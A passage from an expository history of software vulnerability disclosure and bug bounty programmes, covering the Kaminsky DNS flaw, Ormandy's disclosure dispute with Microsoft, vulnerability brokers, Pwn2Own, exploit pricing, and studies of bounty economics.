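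Kaminsky then asked other researchers not to speculate in public for about thirty days. In CircleID's *An Astonishing Collaboration*, he said that people needed time to install the patch and that he did not want anyone to reveal the flaw before his talk in Las Vegas. He offered to share the stage with anyone who worked out the flaw and told him privately.

Many people resented this. Administrators had to change a system their whole organisation depended on without knowing the danger, and one wrote that they could not tell executives to "trust Dan". The patch also failed behind some firewalls and home routers, which rewrote the random port numbers in predictable ways. Thomas Ptacek of the security firm Matasano publicly doubted that there was much to the announcement. Vixie replied to the critics in *Not a Guessing Game*, published on CircleID, asking whether they minded "if we patch the important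 parts of the infrastructure first". On 9 July Kaminsky privately explained the flaw to Ptacek and two other experts, who promised to keep it secret until August. All three were persuaded that it was serious.

The most careful objection came from Halvar Flake, a German researcher who approved of everything except the request for silence. In *DNS Speculation*, Flake (2008) supposed that an average person with some security background would need N days to work out the flaw, and a clever criminal a quarter of that. Without public guessing, he argued, nobody could learn N. If N was four, the criminal would have the attack in a day while administrators believed they had a month. Flake then offered his own guess at the flaw, after spending a few evenings reading a beginner's text on DNS.

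Flake's guess was very close. The same day, 21 July, Matasano posted a full description confirming that he had found the flaw. eWeek reported that Ptacek apologised and said the firm had "dropped the ball". The post came down, but copies had already spread. Sotirov (2008), in *DNS "leak"*, argued that "leak" was the wrong word because Flake already had 95% of the attack. pty (2008) answered that outsiders could not have known whether Flake's attack was the right one, and that Matasano did know and had given its word.

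Within days the Metasploit project, which writes sample attacks for testing, released two that exploited the flaw. About a week after the leak, someone used the method on an AT&T server in Texas to send customers to a copy of Google's home page filled with the attacker's advertisements. Earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed, since the method left little trace.

Flake was right that silence could not hide the flaw for a month. Kaminsky (2008), in *Black Ops 2008*, later said that the first outsider had found it in about two days. Even so, the thirteen days between the patch and the leak gave operators time to protect their servers. At Black Hat, Kaminsky reported that providers had protected more than 120 million broadband customers and that 70% of Fortune 500 companies had patched, though 30 to 40% of name servers were still vulnerable. Kaminsky (2009), in *DNS 2008 and the new (old) nature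 of critical infrastructure*, reported that about 66% of servers had been patched, when he had expected 50% after a year. The publicity probably helped, though it irritated his colleagues, who gave him a mock award for "most overhyped bug" at Black Hat.

This success is hard to copy. Vixie explained that the organisers had mostly given early notice to the large DNS vendors because a few patches would protect many people, and "also we knew all of them personally". Makers of home routers told him that it was hopeless because nobody installed their updates. A finder without Vixie's contacts would have found it much harder to gather those sixteen people.

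The DNS flaw had stayed secret until patches were ready, but a similar effort in 2009 was less successful. Marsh Ray and Steve Dispensa of the security company PhoneFactor found a flaw in how TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, handled renegotiation, in which two computers agree on new security settings during a connection. An attacker positioned between the computers could insert text into the protected exchange. Ray and Dispensa quietly alerted vendors, including Google and Mozilla, and began work on a repair they called Project Mogul. Then Martin Rex of the software company SAP described the flaw on the IETF's public TLS mailing list. Within days there was a working attack against Twitter. The corrected protocol did not arrive until 2010.

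### Ormandy's five days

On Saturday 5 June 2010 Tavis Ormandy, a security engineer at Google, told Microsoft about a flaw in the help system of Windows XP that could let a malicious web page run commands on the visitor's computer. Microsoft confirmed receipt the same day. Ormandy then published the details, with a working demonstration and a temporary fix he had written. Press reports said he had waited five days, and Microsoft said less than four. Time zones explain part of the difference, because the message he published is dated 1.46 a.m. on 10 June in Europe, when it was still the afternoon of 9 June at Microsoft's headquarters.

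Ormandy (2010), in *Microsoft Windows Help Centre Handles Malformed Escape Sequences Incorrectly*, argued that attackers had targeted the Help Centre before and had quite possibly studied it, so quick disclosure was in the public's interest. He believed Microsoft would have ignored a report without a working exploit. He also said that secrecy, "or in PR speak, 'responsible disclosure'", forced researchers to work in isolation on problems that needed several kinds of expertise. According to Computerworld's *Drop 'responsible' from bug disclosures, Microsoft urges*, he said he went public because Microsoft would not commit to a date for a patch. Microsoft answered that it had only asked for the rest of the week to decide.

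Ormandy's case for publishing so soon was weak even by the standards of full-disclosure advocates. RFPolicy gave vendors five working days just to reply, but he published after three, even though Microsoft had replied at once. Microsoft's *Windows Help Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) said that his analysis was incomplete and that attackers could easily bypass his workaround. It also named Google. This annoyed Ormandy, who said he had acted as an individual. Microsoft replied that employees' actions in their line of work should reflect their employer's policies.

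Criminals soon used the flaw. Prince (2010), in *Microsoft Releases Data on Windows Zero-Day Attacks*, reported that Microsoft had counted attacks on more than 10,000 computers by 30 June. By 12 July the count had passed 25,000, though it included failed attempts, and many of the later targets ran versions of Windows that the code could not harm. According to CRN's *What Constitutes Responsible Disclosure?*, Microsoft released a patch in July, about five weeks after Ormandy reported the flaw. His critics could cite the attacks, while his defenders could cite the speed of the patch. Nobody can say how long Microsoft would have taken without the pressure, or whether attackers already knew about the flaw.

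### A new name

On 22 July 2010 Microsoft announced that it would drop the phrase "responsible disclosure" in favour of "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". Mike Reavey, who ran Microsoft's Security Response Center, said the company had been working on the change for months, although the timing made it look like a response to the dispute with Ormandy. In Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Katie Moussouris, a security strategist at the company, credited the term to Jake Kouns of the Open Security Foundation. She also quoted Chris Wysopal, who had helped write the 2002 draft on "responsible" disclosure and now thought the word "too loaded". An international standard then being drafted had already dropped the word from its title.

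CERT/CC considered "responsible" too vague and thought the word led people to argue about who was good or bad instead of looking for a way to deal with the flaw. The old label also favored vendors, because anyone who disagreed with their terms was irresponsible by definition. Dino Dai Zovi, one of the experts Kaminsky had briefed in 2008, made this complaint about Microsoft's strict definition and welcomed the change.

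Most of the practice stayed the same. Finders were still supposed to report privately and hold back the details until the vendor had a tested fix. Reavey called it "the same thing as responsible disclosure, just renamed".

The main addition in Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) was an exception for flaws that attackers were already using. The finder and the vendor could publish advice about these flaws before a patch existed, preferably together and with the emphasis on how users could protect themselves. Moussouris liked having attacks as the trigger because independent observers could check whether they were happening. CERT/CC had made a similar exception in 2000, and Reavey said Microsoft had already worked this way. Microsoft also promised to keep talking to people who chose full disclosure, and to follow the same rules when its own staff found flaws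 in other companies' products.

The new policy would not have given Ormandy what he wanted. Microsoft knew of no attacks on the day he published, so it would still have asked him to wait, with no date for a patch. Reavey thought the company might have made it clearer that it wanted to work with him. Kaminsky said the fundamental question was how long a finder should wait, and Microsoft had left it open. Two days earlier Google had called for a 60-day limit, which Reavey rejected because he thought no single period could suit every flaw.

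CERT/CC also adopted the new name, but its version gave finders more power. If the finder and vendor could not agree on a timetable, or the vendor did not answer, the finder could publish at the end of the period first proposed. Microsoft expected finders to keep waiting for a slow vendor that stayed in contact, unless attacks began.

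## How companies came to pay for flaws, 1995 to 2016

When rain forest puppy advised people who found flaws in 2000 not to ask vendors for money, almost no vendor was offering any. Over the next sixteen years, security firms began buying flaws so that they could protect their own customers early, a hacking contest offered cash prizes for attacks carried out in front of reporters, and large software vendors started paying for flaws one after another. Microsoft, which already got most of its reports free, did not start paying until 2013. In 2016 the US Defense Department paid outsiders to break into its websites.

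### Netscape's $1,000

Rewards for finding mistakes are older than the web. Chris Evans, who started Google's bounty, told Fisher (2021), in *Uprising in the Valley*, that in his talks he always started the history of bounties in 1981 with the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who paid readers for finding errors in his books. In 1983 Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its new operating system, according to Duo's oral history of bounties.

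Netscape, maker of the then-popular web browser Navigator, made the first well-known cash offer specifically for security flaws. In September 1995, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner showed how to break Navigator's encryption in 25 seconds. A small internet provider in Berkeley then offered a reward for flaws in software advertised as secure (sameer, 1995, *Community ConneXion Offers Reward for Exposing Encryption Flaws*). Three weeks later, Netscape launched its own "Bugs Bounty" for the test version of Navigator 2.0.

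On the same mailing list, Alice de 'nonymous (1995) copied out Netscape's rules in *Bugs Bounty??* to mock them. Under those rules, a severe ordinary bug won a place in a draw for 100 mugs and polo shirts, a security bug earned an item from the company's shop, and a severe security bug earned $1,000. Netscape rewarded only bugs that it could reproduce and that nobody had found before. It alone decided which bugs were severe, and it took ownership of every entry. The critic calculated that the 50 mugs together cost Netscape about as much as one of its shares.

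Netscape's offer ended when the finished browser shipped. A spokeswoman told the Associated Press, in *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks*, that the company wanted to find loopholes early so that the release would be "as solid as possible". Few vendors copied the idea over the next nine years.

### The brokers

In August 2002 the security firm iDefense began buying flaws in other companies' products. Pedram Amini, who joined to check the submissions, recalled in Duo's history that the founders searched the Bugtraq mailing list and a newer one, Full Disclosure, for people who had published flaws, and emailed them an offer. iDefense offered up to $400 for a report, and more for exclusive rights (Delio, 2002, *Bug Finders*, Wired). iDefense told its subscribers about the flaw early and reported it to the vendor.

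Many finders disliked iDefense's offer to pay for flaws. Some thought it was too low. H.D. Moore, a researcher, called the sum trivial compared with what iDefense would earn by reselling the information, and in the Full Disclosure thread *IDEFENSE PAYING $$$ FOR VULNS* (2002), Georgi Guninski proposed "some kind of 'trade union'" to push the price up. Others thought any price was dangerous. A.J. Reznor told Delio that someone sinister could outbid iDefense, and some people feared that finders would pay programmers to plant flaws for them to discover. Marquis Grove, who ran a security news site, also disliked the offer until he considered that everyone except the researchers was making money from their work. Symantec, for example, had just paid $75 million for the company that ran Bugtraq.

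Other bidders came, as Reznor had predicted, but the next one to advertise was another security company. In July 2005 TippingPoint, a division of 3Com that sold devices for blocking attacks on networks, launched the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI). ZDI bought flaws, wrote filters to protect TippingPoint's customers, and gave the details to vendors free of charge. Sellers had to sign a confidentiality agreement, according to eWeek's *3Com Pays Up for Vulnerability Data* (2005). eWeek's *Price War* reported that iDefense doubled its prices within days.

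The first flaw ZDI bought was in a Symantec product. TippingPoint reported it on 12 September 2005, and its customers had protection nearly a month before Symantec released a patch, according to Help Net Security's *3Com's Zero Day Initiative Alleviates First Threat Discovered Through Program*. The broker was selling this early protection. Trend Micro (2025), which now owns ZDI, says customers are protected more than two months before a patch on average.

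This gave brokers an awkward incentive to prefer slow vendors, because subscribers gained nothing extra if a patch arrived the next day. ZDI responded by setting vendors a deadline and publishing flaws if they missed it. Shepherd's question about whether attackers could subscribe to ISS also applied to iDefense. But the brokers did report flaws to vendors that might otherwise not have heard about them, and they spared finders from dealing with hostile legal departments.

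Checking the submissions was most of the work. Amini said that iDefense paid for some early reports that were close to trolling, to prove that it would pay. iDefense processed 613 submissions in 2005 and disclosed 180 confirmed flaws (iDefense, 2006). Michael Sutton, who ran its laboratory, told Naraine (2005), in *Paying for Flaws Pays Off for iDefense*, that hiring staff to find as many flaws would "cost a ton of money". Amini noticed that different sellers often submitted the same flaw. Once, three researchers in different parts of the world submitted the same one at around the same time, each having found it in a different way.

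### Mozilla pays some of its volunteers

On 2 August 2004 the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit that had inherited Netscape's browser code, offered $500 for each critical security flaw. Mozilla's *Program harnesses power of the open source community to identify security vulnerabilities* (2004) named two outside backers, the Linux company Linspire and the entrepreneur Mark Shuttleworth, who matched the first $5,000 in public donations.

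Most of Mozilla's contributors were unpaid, and some asked why the foundation should reward people who found security flaws but not those who fixed them or wrote new features. Lucas Adamski, who later ran security engineering there, explained to Duo that nobody else would pay a volunteer for a feature, but an underground market would pay for a flaw. That explains why Mozilla might need to pay for reports of flaws, but it does not make the arrangement fair to volunteers who write patches, since their work helps users as much but has no underground buyers.

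At least one opponent of the brokers, Firas Raouf of eEye Digital Security, told Naraine that people should not make a business of finding flaws, but approved of vendors paying for flaws in their own products as part of quality control.

### Pwn2Own

The hacking contest Pwn2Own began with a dispute about disclosure. Dragos Ruiu, who ran the CanSecWest security conference in Vancouver, told Duo that he had sent Apple an advance copy of a talk about flaws in its products, and that Apple's lawyer had sent the speaker a cease-and-desist letter. Ruiu decided to replace the talk with a public contest. In 2007 he invited reporters and offered a MacBook to the first person who could hack it.

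Dino Dai Zovi found the flaw while working from his apartment, and his friend Shane Macaulay carried out the attack in Vancouver and kept the laptop. Dai Zovi had entered for the credit, but ZDI then offered him $10,000 for the details of the flaw, and he accepted.

The contest became an annual event. Aaron Portnoy, who judged the early rounds for ZDI, said that vendors began timing patches to fix flaws just before it opened. At first ZDI gave vendors the exploits only after the event, so vendors had to answer reporters' questions about flaws they had not seen. Later it handed over the details on the spot. According to Gorenc (2020), in *15 Years of the Zero Day Initiative*, some teams reported flaws to vendors shortly before the contest in the hope of spoiling a rival's entry, which also benefited users.

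The contest could also give finders a reason to keep quiet. Charlie Miller, who won four times, once arrived with two exploits for Apple's Safari browser and learned that the rules allowed only one win. He could have given Apple the other one for free, but he "didn't really see the point". He kept it for a year, found that it still worked, and won again with it. Anyone else who had found the flaw could have used it against Safari's users during that year.

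### What Miller learned by selling

Miller had worked for the US National Security Agency for five years and knew what other buyers might pay. His paper *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) collected the prices he could find. The table shows some of them.

| What was for sale | Price | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flaw reported to Mozilla | $500 | Mozilla's published rate |
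| Flaw sold to iDefense or ZDI | $2,000–10,000 | David Maynor, SecureWorks |
| "Weaponized" exploit | $20,000–30,000 | David Maynor, SecureWorks |
| Exploit for Windows Vista | $50,000 | Raimund Genes, Trend Micro |
| Exploit for Internet Explorer | $60,000–120,000 | H.D. Moore |
| Significant, reliable exploit | $125,000 | Adriel Desautels, a broker |
| "Some exploits" | $200,000–250,000 | A government official |

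The gap between $500 and six figures is too wide for exaggeration to explain, although most of these figures are hearsay and Desautels earned his living from high prices. Criminal buyers did not always pay the most. Miller's list includes an underground sale of a Windows exploit for $4,000, which a legitimate broker might have matched.

Part of the difference is labour. Mozilla wanted to know that a flaw existed, while a government agency wanted a tool that worked reliably against many versions of the target. Adamski described turning a flaw into such a tool as "a pain in the butt". The other part is secrecy. If an agency expects an exploit to be worth $10,000 a month and nobody else learns of the flaw for a year, the agency gets $120,000 of use from it. If the seller also tells the vendor, and a patch reaches the targets after two months, the agency gets $20,000. So it will pay several times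 as much if the seller promises not to tell anyone else. A vendor pays to end the secrecy early, and until 2010 most vendors could get flaws reported to them free.

A seller's promise to keep a flaw secret is hard to enforce, because the seller still knows about the flaw after selling it. If the flaw becomes public, the buyer will struggle to prove that the seller told anyone. Dave Aitel, whose company bought flaws, told a reporter that "Sometimes we get burnt, sometimes not."

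Sellers had a worse problem because they could not prove a flaw's value without revealing the flaw itself. Miller gives the example of a flaw in a well-known file-transfer server. If the seller says that it can be exploited reliably and without a password, a competent buyer knows which small piece of code to read and can find the flaw. A patch could also make a flaw worthless overnight, so sellers had to find a buyer quickly in a market with no published prices or list of buyers.

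In the summer of 2005, Miller found a flaw in a common Linux program. The NSA, his former employer, took until July 2006 to clear it for release. A friend with government contacts then offered it around for a 10% cut. One agency bid $10,000, and another agreed to $80,000 so quickly that Miller suspected he had asked for too little. The agreement depended on the exploit working against a particular version of Linux, so he had to hand it over for testing. After two weeks without an answer, he grew nervous and posted a hash of the file, a short code that could later prove he had possessed it, in a nonsense message to a public mailing list. He settled for $50,000. His timeline of the sale includes no report to the program's maintainers.

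Miller's other attempt to sell a flaw failed. In January 2007 an acquaintance found a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint, and Miller helped him look for a buyer. They received offers as low as $5,000 and agreed on a price of $12,000 with a security company. Then they learned that Microsoft had already patched the flaw, 24 days after the acquaintance found it.

Miller wanted auctions, trusted intermediaries and open prices. These would have helped sellers but done little for users, who benefit only if the buyer tells the vendor about the flaw. Schneier took up that problem a few years later in *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security*, when large defence contractors had entered the trade. He had always argued that looking for flaws made everyone safer, because finders gained mainly in reputation and so had a reason to disclose, but a buyer who pays for secrecy removes that reason.

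### No More Free Bugs

At CanSecWest in March 2009, Miller announced that he would stop giving flaws to vendors, while Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov held up a cardboard sign reading "No More Free Bugs". According to Threatpost's *No more free bugs for software vendors*, Dai Zovi argued that finders risked lawsuits and had no protection as whistle-blowers, and that vendors who relied on free work were failing the customers who paid them. In *No more free bugs (and WOOT)*, Miller (2009) urged researchers to put the campaign's logo on their conference slides.

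Joanna Rutkowska, another researcher, answered Miller the same day. She did not believe that researchers worked for nothing, since many earned a reputation and then a job. She also saw no reason for vendors to care if the reports stopped. Miller told another doubter on the list, Julien Tinnes, that vendors were meant to suffer, because attackers would keep finding flaws and would use more of them in real attacks. He admitted that the idea might not work.

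Miller later decided that the protest had failed. He told Duo that many people he knew did stop reporting flaws, but after about nine months he and a friend realised that the vendors were "happy as hell". With fewer reports, vendors had fewer patches to write, and their software looked more secure because customers judged a product partly by its patches and could not count unreported flaws. This is one man's recollection, and nobody measured the drop in reports, but it fits what Rutkowska predicted. It also explains why a boycott was a much weaker threat than full disclosure, which could put a working exploit on Bugtraq that the vendor could not ignore.

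### Google's rules and how a bounty works

Google announced a bounty for Chromium, the open-source project behind its Chrome browser, on 28 January 2010. In the announcement, Google thanked Mozilla for the idea and did not mention the protest. Evans said the hardest part was working out how a large corporation could pay individuals. Chromium Blog's *Encouraging More Chromium Security Research* (2010) set out the rules as questions and answers, and organizers of other bounties have had to settle the same points.

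**Scope** is the list of products and kinds of flaw a bounty pays for. Chromium accepted flaws in the browser, its test versions and shared components such as image libraries. It excluded flaws in other companies' plug-ins and the underlying operating system, and barred anyone who had worked on the affected code. When a bounty covers live websites, as Google's second one did from November 2010, the scope also defines which servers people may attack. Dai Zovi thought this changed the finder's position completely, because the company had asked for the report and the offer of payment created something like a contract.

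How much a company pays for a flaw depends largely on its severity. Companies rank a flaw by what an attacker could do with it and how easily, and many now use CVSS, an industry formula that scores flaws from 0 to 10. Chromium concentrated on flaws of high or critical impact. Its basic reward was $500, the same as Mozilla's, and a panel of five could award $1,337 (digits that spell "leet", hacker slang for elite) for an especially severe or clever find. By July 2010 Mozilla had raised its top reward to $3,000 and Google had gone to $3,133.70, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft*. Google also paid extra for a good write-up or a patch.

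Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, and pays no one if it already knew about it. The rule rewards speed, but it is hard on later finders, who may have done just as much work and usually have to take the vendor's word that someone else was first.

Companies have to triage reports before paying for any, and Facebook's later programme shows how much work that can be. Meta (2021), Facebook's parent company, counted more than 150,000 reports in ten years and paid for about 7,800 of them, or one in nineteen. It paid out $14 million, about $1,800 for each successful report but only $93 for each one received. Skilled finders earn much more than that average, but careless ones can send in dozens of reports without earning anything, and the burden falls mainly on the people who have to read them.

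The programs also differed on publication. ZDI's sellers promised silence, and iDefense bought exclusive rights. Chromium paid finders who published after the fix, and credited them in its release notes. It did not rule out paying those who published earlier, calling responsible disclosure "a two-way street" and accepting that Google had to fix serious bugs in a reasonable time. Evans told Fisher that "Money wasn't used to buy silence". He wanted finders to talk directly to the engineers who owned the code, and thought fixing a flaw quickly was one of the best ways to bring a finder back.

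Chromium Blog's *Celebrating Six Months of Chromium Security Rewards* (2010) reported that the money had attracted some people who would not otherwise have taken part. Lemos's *Does Microsoft Need Bug Bounties?* reported that Chromium received reports at three times the earlier average rate for many months. Reports about Google's websites rose fivefold after their bounty opened, and 85% of the people sending them had never reported anything to Google before. These figures come from Google and measure reports, not user safety, but they show that a few hundred dollars could attract people whom credit alone had not.

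### Facebook's first weekend

By 2011 Facebook was hiring outside firms to run a penetration test, a paid attempt to break in, every week. Alex Rice, who ran product security there, told Fisher that 52 tests had produced about 80 vulnerabilities and that his team felt confident. After one lunch with Evans, Facebook opened a bounty on a Friday at the end of July. By Monday morning, Rice said, it had about 300 confirmed vulnerabilities.

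The 300 reports are hard to reconcile with what Facebook paid. It paid at least $500 for a valid report, and *Facebook bounty hunters paid* (Martin, 2011) put the total for the first three weeks at $40,000, enough for 80 payments at most. Either Facebook had not yet paid for most of the 300, or many were duplicates, or Rice remembered the number as higher than it was. The first weekend of a bounty program also brings in flaws that people have been holding for months, and over the following ten years Facebook paid for about 15 reports a week. Even 80 paid reports in three weeks would have equalled a year's work by the professional testers, at a small cost.

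In 2011, Facebook offered rewards for security bugs, but only to the first person to "responsibly disclose" each one (AFP, *Facebook offers rewards to security bug hunters*, 2011). Other companies soon followed. PayPal's security chief, Michael Barrett, had doubted that paying people who found bugs was wise, but he started a bounty in 2012 and said the data had proved him wrong.

### How Moussouris persuaded Microsoft

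Microsoft told Naraine in 2005 that it had never paid private individuals for information about bugs. In 2008 the executive in charge of its security response said publicly that it never would while he worked there. Katie Moussouris, who had joined the company before that statement, wanted to pay but was in no position to contradict him. In 2011 she was still defending the policy in public, telling Lemos that outbidding criminals and governments would achieve nothing because they would offer more.

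There were serious arguments against paying for flaws. Mike Reavey of Microsoft said that up to 80% of vulnerabilities in the company's products were reported to it privately and for free. iTnews' *Microsoft still bucks bug bounty trend* reported that his team received between 100,000 and 200,000 emails a year, of which about 150 described vulnerabilities. Paying might mostly have added emails that described no flaw. Reavey also argued that buying flaws one at a time was not a long-term strategy. He preferred the BlueHat Prize, a contest with a $200,000 top award that Moussouris had set up in 2011 for defences that block a whole class of attacks.

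Moussouris described her campaign in *Celebrating 10 Years of Microsoft's Bug Bounties* (2023), published by Luta Security, the company she later founded. She first argued that, at $5,000 a flaw, Microsoft could pay for flaws in Windows, Office and Internet Explorer, going back three versions of each, for under $1.9 million, less than the cost of creating and testing a single emergency patch. Her managers were unmoved because they were already getting the flaws for free.

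Microsoft disliked other people's deadlines. A flaw that came through ZDI cost the company nothing, but ZDI would publish the details if the patch took too long. Her managers agreed to pay for direct reports if she could show that brokers were sending in more flaws than researchers were reporting directly, which took at least two years of data. In 2010, researchers still asked for no money for more than 90% of the serious flaws they reported directly to Microsoft, according to CRN's *Microsoft* (2014). Over the next two years the trend turned, and brokers sent in more Internet Explorer flaws than researchers reported directly.

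Moussouris also saw from the data where a small payment would work. Brokers seldom bought flaws in test versions, because their customers were not using them yet. Researchers who found such flaws therefore held them until the finished product shipped and the brokers would pay. If Microsoft paid during the test period, it would have almost no competition. It would also learn of flaws at the best time, since a repair made before release leaves no patch gap for attackers. Microsoft's *Filling A Gap In the Vulnerability Market* (2013), which Moussouris wrote, called trying to be the highest bidder "a checkers move".

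Microsoft announced three programmes in June 2013 (*Heart of Blue Gold*, 2013). One offered up to $11,000 for a critical flaw in the preview of Internet Explorer 11, but only for the first 30 days. Another offered up to $100,000 for a new technique that could defeat the general defences built into Windows, and the third offered up to $50,000 more for an idea that would block such a technique. The two larger rewards answered Reavey's objection, because a new technique can make many flaws exploitable and a defence against it can protect against all of them.

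The browser bounty brought in 18 reports in 30 days for less than $28,000. Four described flaws that let an attacker escape the sandbox, which confines web pages. Microsoft's *Bounty News Update* (2013) compared this with the first 30 days of testing for Internet Explorer 10, when the company had received no report serious enough for a security bulletin. A comparison of two product cycles is weak evidence, and some of the 18 reports were of medium severity. But researchers had said they were holding flaws back for the brokers, and they reported flaws when Microsoft paid earlier in the product cycle. By February 2014 the three programmes had cost $253,000. In the year to June 2023 Microsoft paid $13.8 million in bounties.

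Google had meanwhile been paying for some of Microsoft's flaws. An attack on Chrome sometimes also needed a flaw in Windows, and Evans wanted to reward every part of a finder's work, so Google paid $5,000 for the Windows part. Moussouris told Fisher that she used this to get $100,000 from her own budget for the Internet Bug Bounty, a joint fund for flaws in software that many companies depend on. Google then stopped paying for Windows flaws.

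### T-shirts and platforms

In September 2013 the Swiss testing firm High-Tech Bridge told Yahoo about flaws that could let an attacker take over any Yahoo email account if its owner clicked on a malicious link. Yahoo thanked the firm and offered a discount code worth $12.50 per flaw at the shop where it sold company T-shirts, according to Graham Cluley's *Serious Yahoo bug discovered*. Bitdefender reported that the firm said Yahoo had rejected its first report as a duplicate without offering proof.

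Ramses Martinez, the Yahoo director responsible, explained that the company had no formal reward. He had been buying T-shirts with his own money to thank people who reported flaws, and he switched to gift vouchers when some said they already had the shirt. Yahoo then moved to cash rewards. Ten years earlier, a free shirt would have been more than most vendors gave. By 2013, such a small reward made headlines, even though no law or standard required Yahoo to pay anything.

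Companies without Google's engineers had practical reasons to hesitate. In about 2012, Casey Ellis, an Australian who sold security testing, asked his clients why they did not put up a web page and invite the internet to attack them. They all told him much the same thing, that they did not trust hackers, could not manage a conversation with so many strangers, might not be able to fix everything, and did not know how to pay somebody in Uzbekistan. On the flight home he had the idea for Bugcrowd, a company that would handle all of this for a fee, and he registered the name that night.

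HackerOne grew out of Facebook's programme. Three Dutch testers had listed 100 technology companies and found a flaw in every one, but had very little success getting anyone to listen. Facebook hired them for some of its weekly tests, and they later founded HackerOne with Rice. Rice said that most development teams lacked the staff to handle the reports a bounty brought in. Gorenc, who was at ZDI, recalled that the volume of reports surprised some vendors, who struggled to keep up.

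The platforms took over triage and payment, and gave finders one place to build a record across many companies. However, Rice told Fisher that HackerOne could hide a finder's name from the customer but not from itself or the police. Someone who had found a flaw while doing something illegal still had good reason to stay away.

### Hack the Pentagon

From 18 April to 12 May 2016, the US Defense Department used HackerOne's platform to run the federal government's first bug bounty. It covered five public websites, including defense.gov, but no system that held secrets or ran weapons. Participants had to register and agree to a background check, a restriction that CISA's 2020 directive forbade in agencies' disclosure policies.

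Defense Secretary Ash Carter announced the pilot's results in June. More than 1,400 people had registered, more than 250 had sent in at least one report, and 138 reports described real, previously unreported flaws that qualified for payment. The pilot cost $150,000, about half of which went to the finders, an average of roughly $540 a flaw. Carter said a security audit by an outside firm would have cost more than $1 million. The saving is the sponsor's estimate, since nobody ran that audit, and a contractor might have examined more than the pilot's five public websites. The bounty also gave everyone who registered written permission to attack military websites. Without permission, they could have been prosecuted under the computer-crime law used to convict Robert Morris.

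## What bounty programmes find in deployed software

The Pentagon could only guess how much its bounty had saved. Browsers allow a better comparison because Google and Mozilla list the flaws they fix, and by 2013 both had been paying outsiders to report browser flaws for at least three years.

### The price of a browser flaw

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) compared three years of rewards at Google and Mozilla. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 rewards for flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190 rewards for flaws in Firefox, so each spent a little under $200,000 a year. Bounty hunters reported 28% of the fixed flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

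Google got more than twice as many flaws per dollar as Mozilla. Mozilla paid a flat $3,000, while Google usually paid $500 or $1,000 and occasionally $10,000, an average of about $1,160. A small chance of a large reward seems to have attracted people at least as well as a generous fixed rate. Firefox had far more critical flaws, which Finifter and colleagues attributed to the way the browser was built.

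SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts* reports a comparison between the cost of browser bounties and the cost of an employee. A browser developer on $100,000 a year, plus 50% for overheads, costs about $500 a day, while Chrome's bounty cost $485 a day and Firefox's $658. If the bounty figures are per calendar day, the programmes cost about $177,000 and $240,000 a year, as much as 1.2 and 1.6 developers.

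Over three years, Google paid about $400,000 in 371 rewards for flaws in released versions of Chrome, or $1,080 each. Its most prolific employee found 263 flaws. If finding them took the same three years and cost $450,000, each cost about $1,700. Most employees find far fewer. SiliconANGLE's *Vulnerability Rewards Programs Pay Greater Economic Rewards than Hiring Full-Time Researchers* (2013) reports the study's conclusion that bounties could be as much as 100 times more cost-effective than hiring. At Chrome's average reward, $450,000 would pay for about 417 flaws, so that ratio would apply to an employee who found only about four in three years.

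This calculation overstates the value of bounties. It includes the rewards but not the cost of the engineers who read the reports, and Facebook rejected eighteen reports for every one it paid for. Employees also do other work, such as preventing flaws in new code. Some of the 371 flaws might have been found without a bounty.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) found that the kinds of flaw insiders and outsiders discovered in Chromium and Firefox differed significantly, so outsiders were not just finding the same flaws sooner. But browsers are unusually good targets for a bounty. Finifter and colleagues expected bounties to work best for well-known software, and less well for vendors that lose little when someone breaks in.

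### Why a crowd finds more than a few experts

Many companies run their bounties through a platform. At Penn State University, Mingyi Zhao, Jens Grossklags and Kai Chen studied three and a half years of activity on Wooyun, then China's leading platform for reporting flaws in websites. According to Dark Reading's *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures*, 3,254 people had disclosed 16,446 flaws there, about five each. As the community grew, its members reported more kinds of flaws in more websites. According to Route Fifty's *More white hats improve security, researchers demonstrate* (2015), the researchers advised companies to attract as many hunters as possible rather than concentrate on the best ones.

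In 2015 Zhao, Grossklags and Peng Liu compared Wooyun with HackerOne. Companies that paid more received more reports, but a considerable number of companies on HackerOne received fewer reports over time.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, tried to explain both the value of having many people search and the decline. They collected data on the rewards that 35 public HackerOne programmes had paid up to February 2016. They started from an older theory of software testing, in which each person's skills and habits lead them to test software in a particular way and find the flaws it exposes. That person then stops finding new ones, but a newcomer with other habits may quickly find more.

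Their model describes one hunter working on one programme. After each find, the chance of going on to another shrinks by a constant fraction, while the hunter's total earnings grow, partly because later finds tend to pay better. The expected payoff at each find is the chance of reaching it multiplied by the total earned by then. If this payoff falls with each find, the hunter does better to move to another programme.

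Suppose that a hunter is sure of a first find worth $500, and that with each further find the chance of getting that far halves while total earnings grow by half. The expected payoff is $500 for the first find, $375 for the second (half of $750) and about $280 for the third (a quarter of $1,125). To stop the expected payoff from falling and keep the hunter, the company would have to raise rewards until total earnings doubled with every find.

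The HackerOne data followed the same pattern. By the fitted curves, a hunter's tenth find in a programme was about 70 times rarer than the first, while total earnings by then were 25 times larger, so the expected payoff fell to about 35% of its starting value. For hunters who spread their work over all the programmes, a tenth find was only 11 times rarer and earnings were 17 times larger, so the expected payoff rose by about half. Maillart and colleagues had no data on the hours people spent looking, but if later flaws take longer to find, hunters have even more reason to move to another programme.

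Reports to a company's programme peaked within weeks of its launch and then declined, roughly in proportion to the time since launch raised to the power −0.4. A programme that got 100 reports in its first week could expect about 40 in the tenth and 20 a year later. Twitter was an exception and received reports at a nearly constant rate. Each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about one fewer report to every existing programme.

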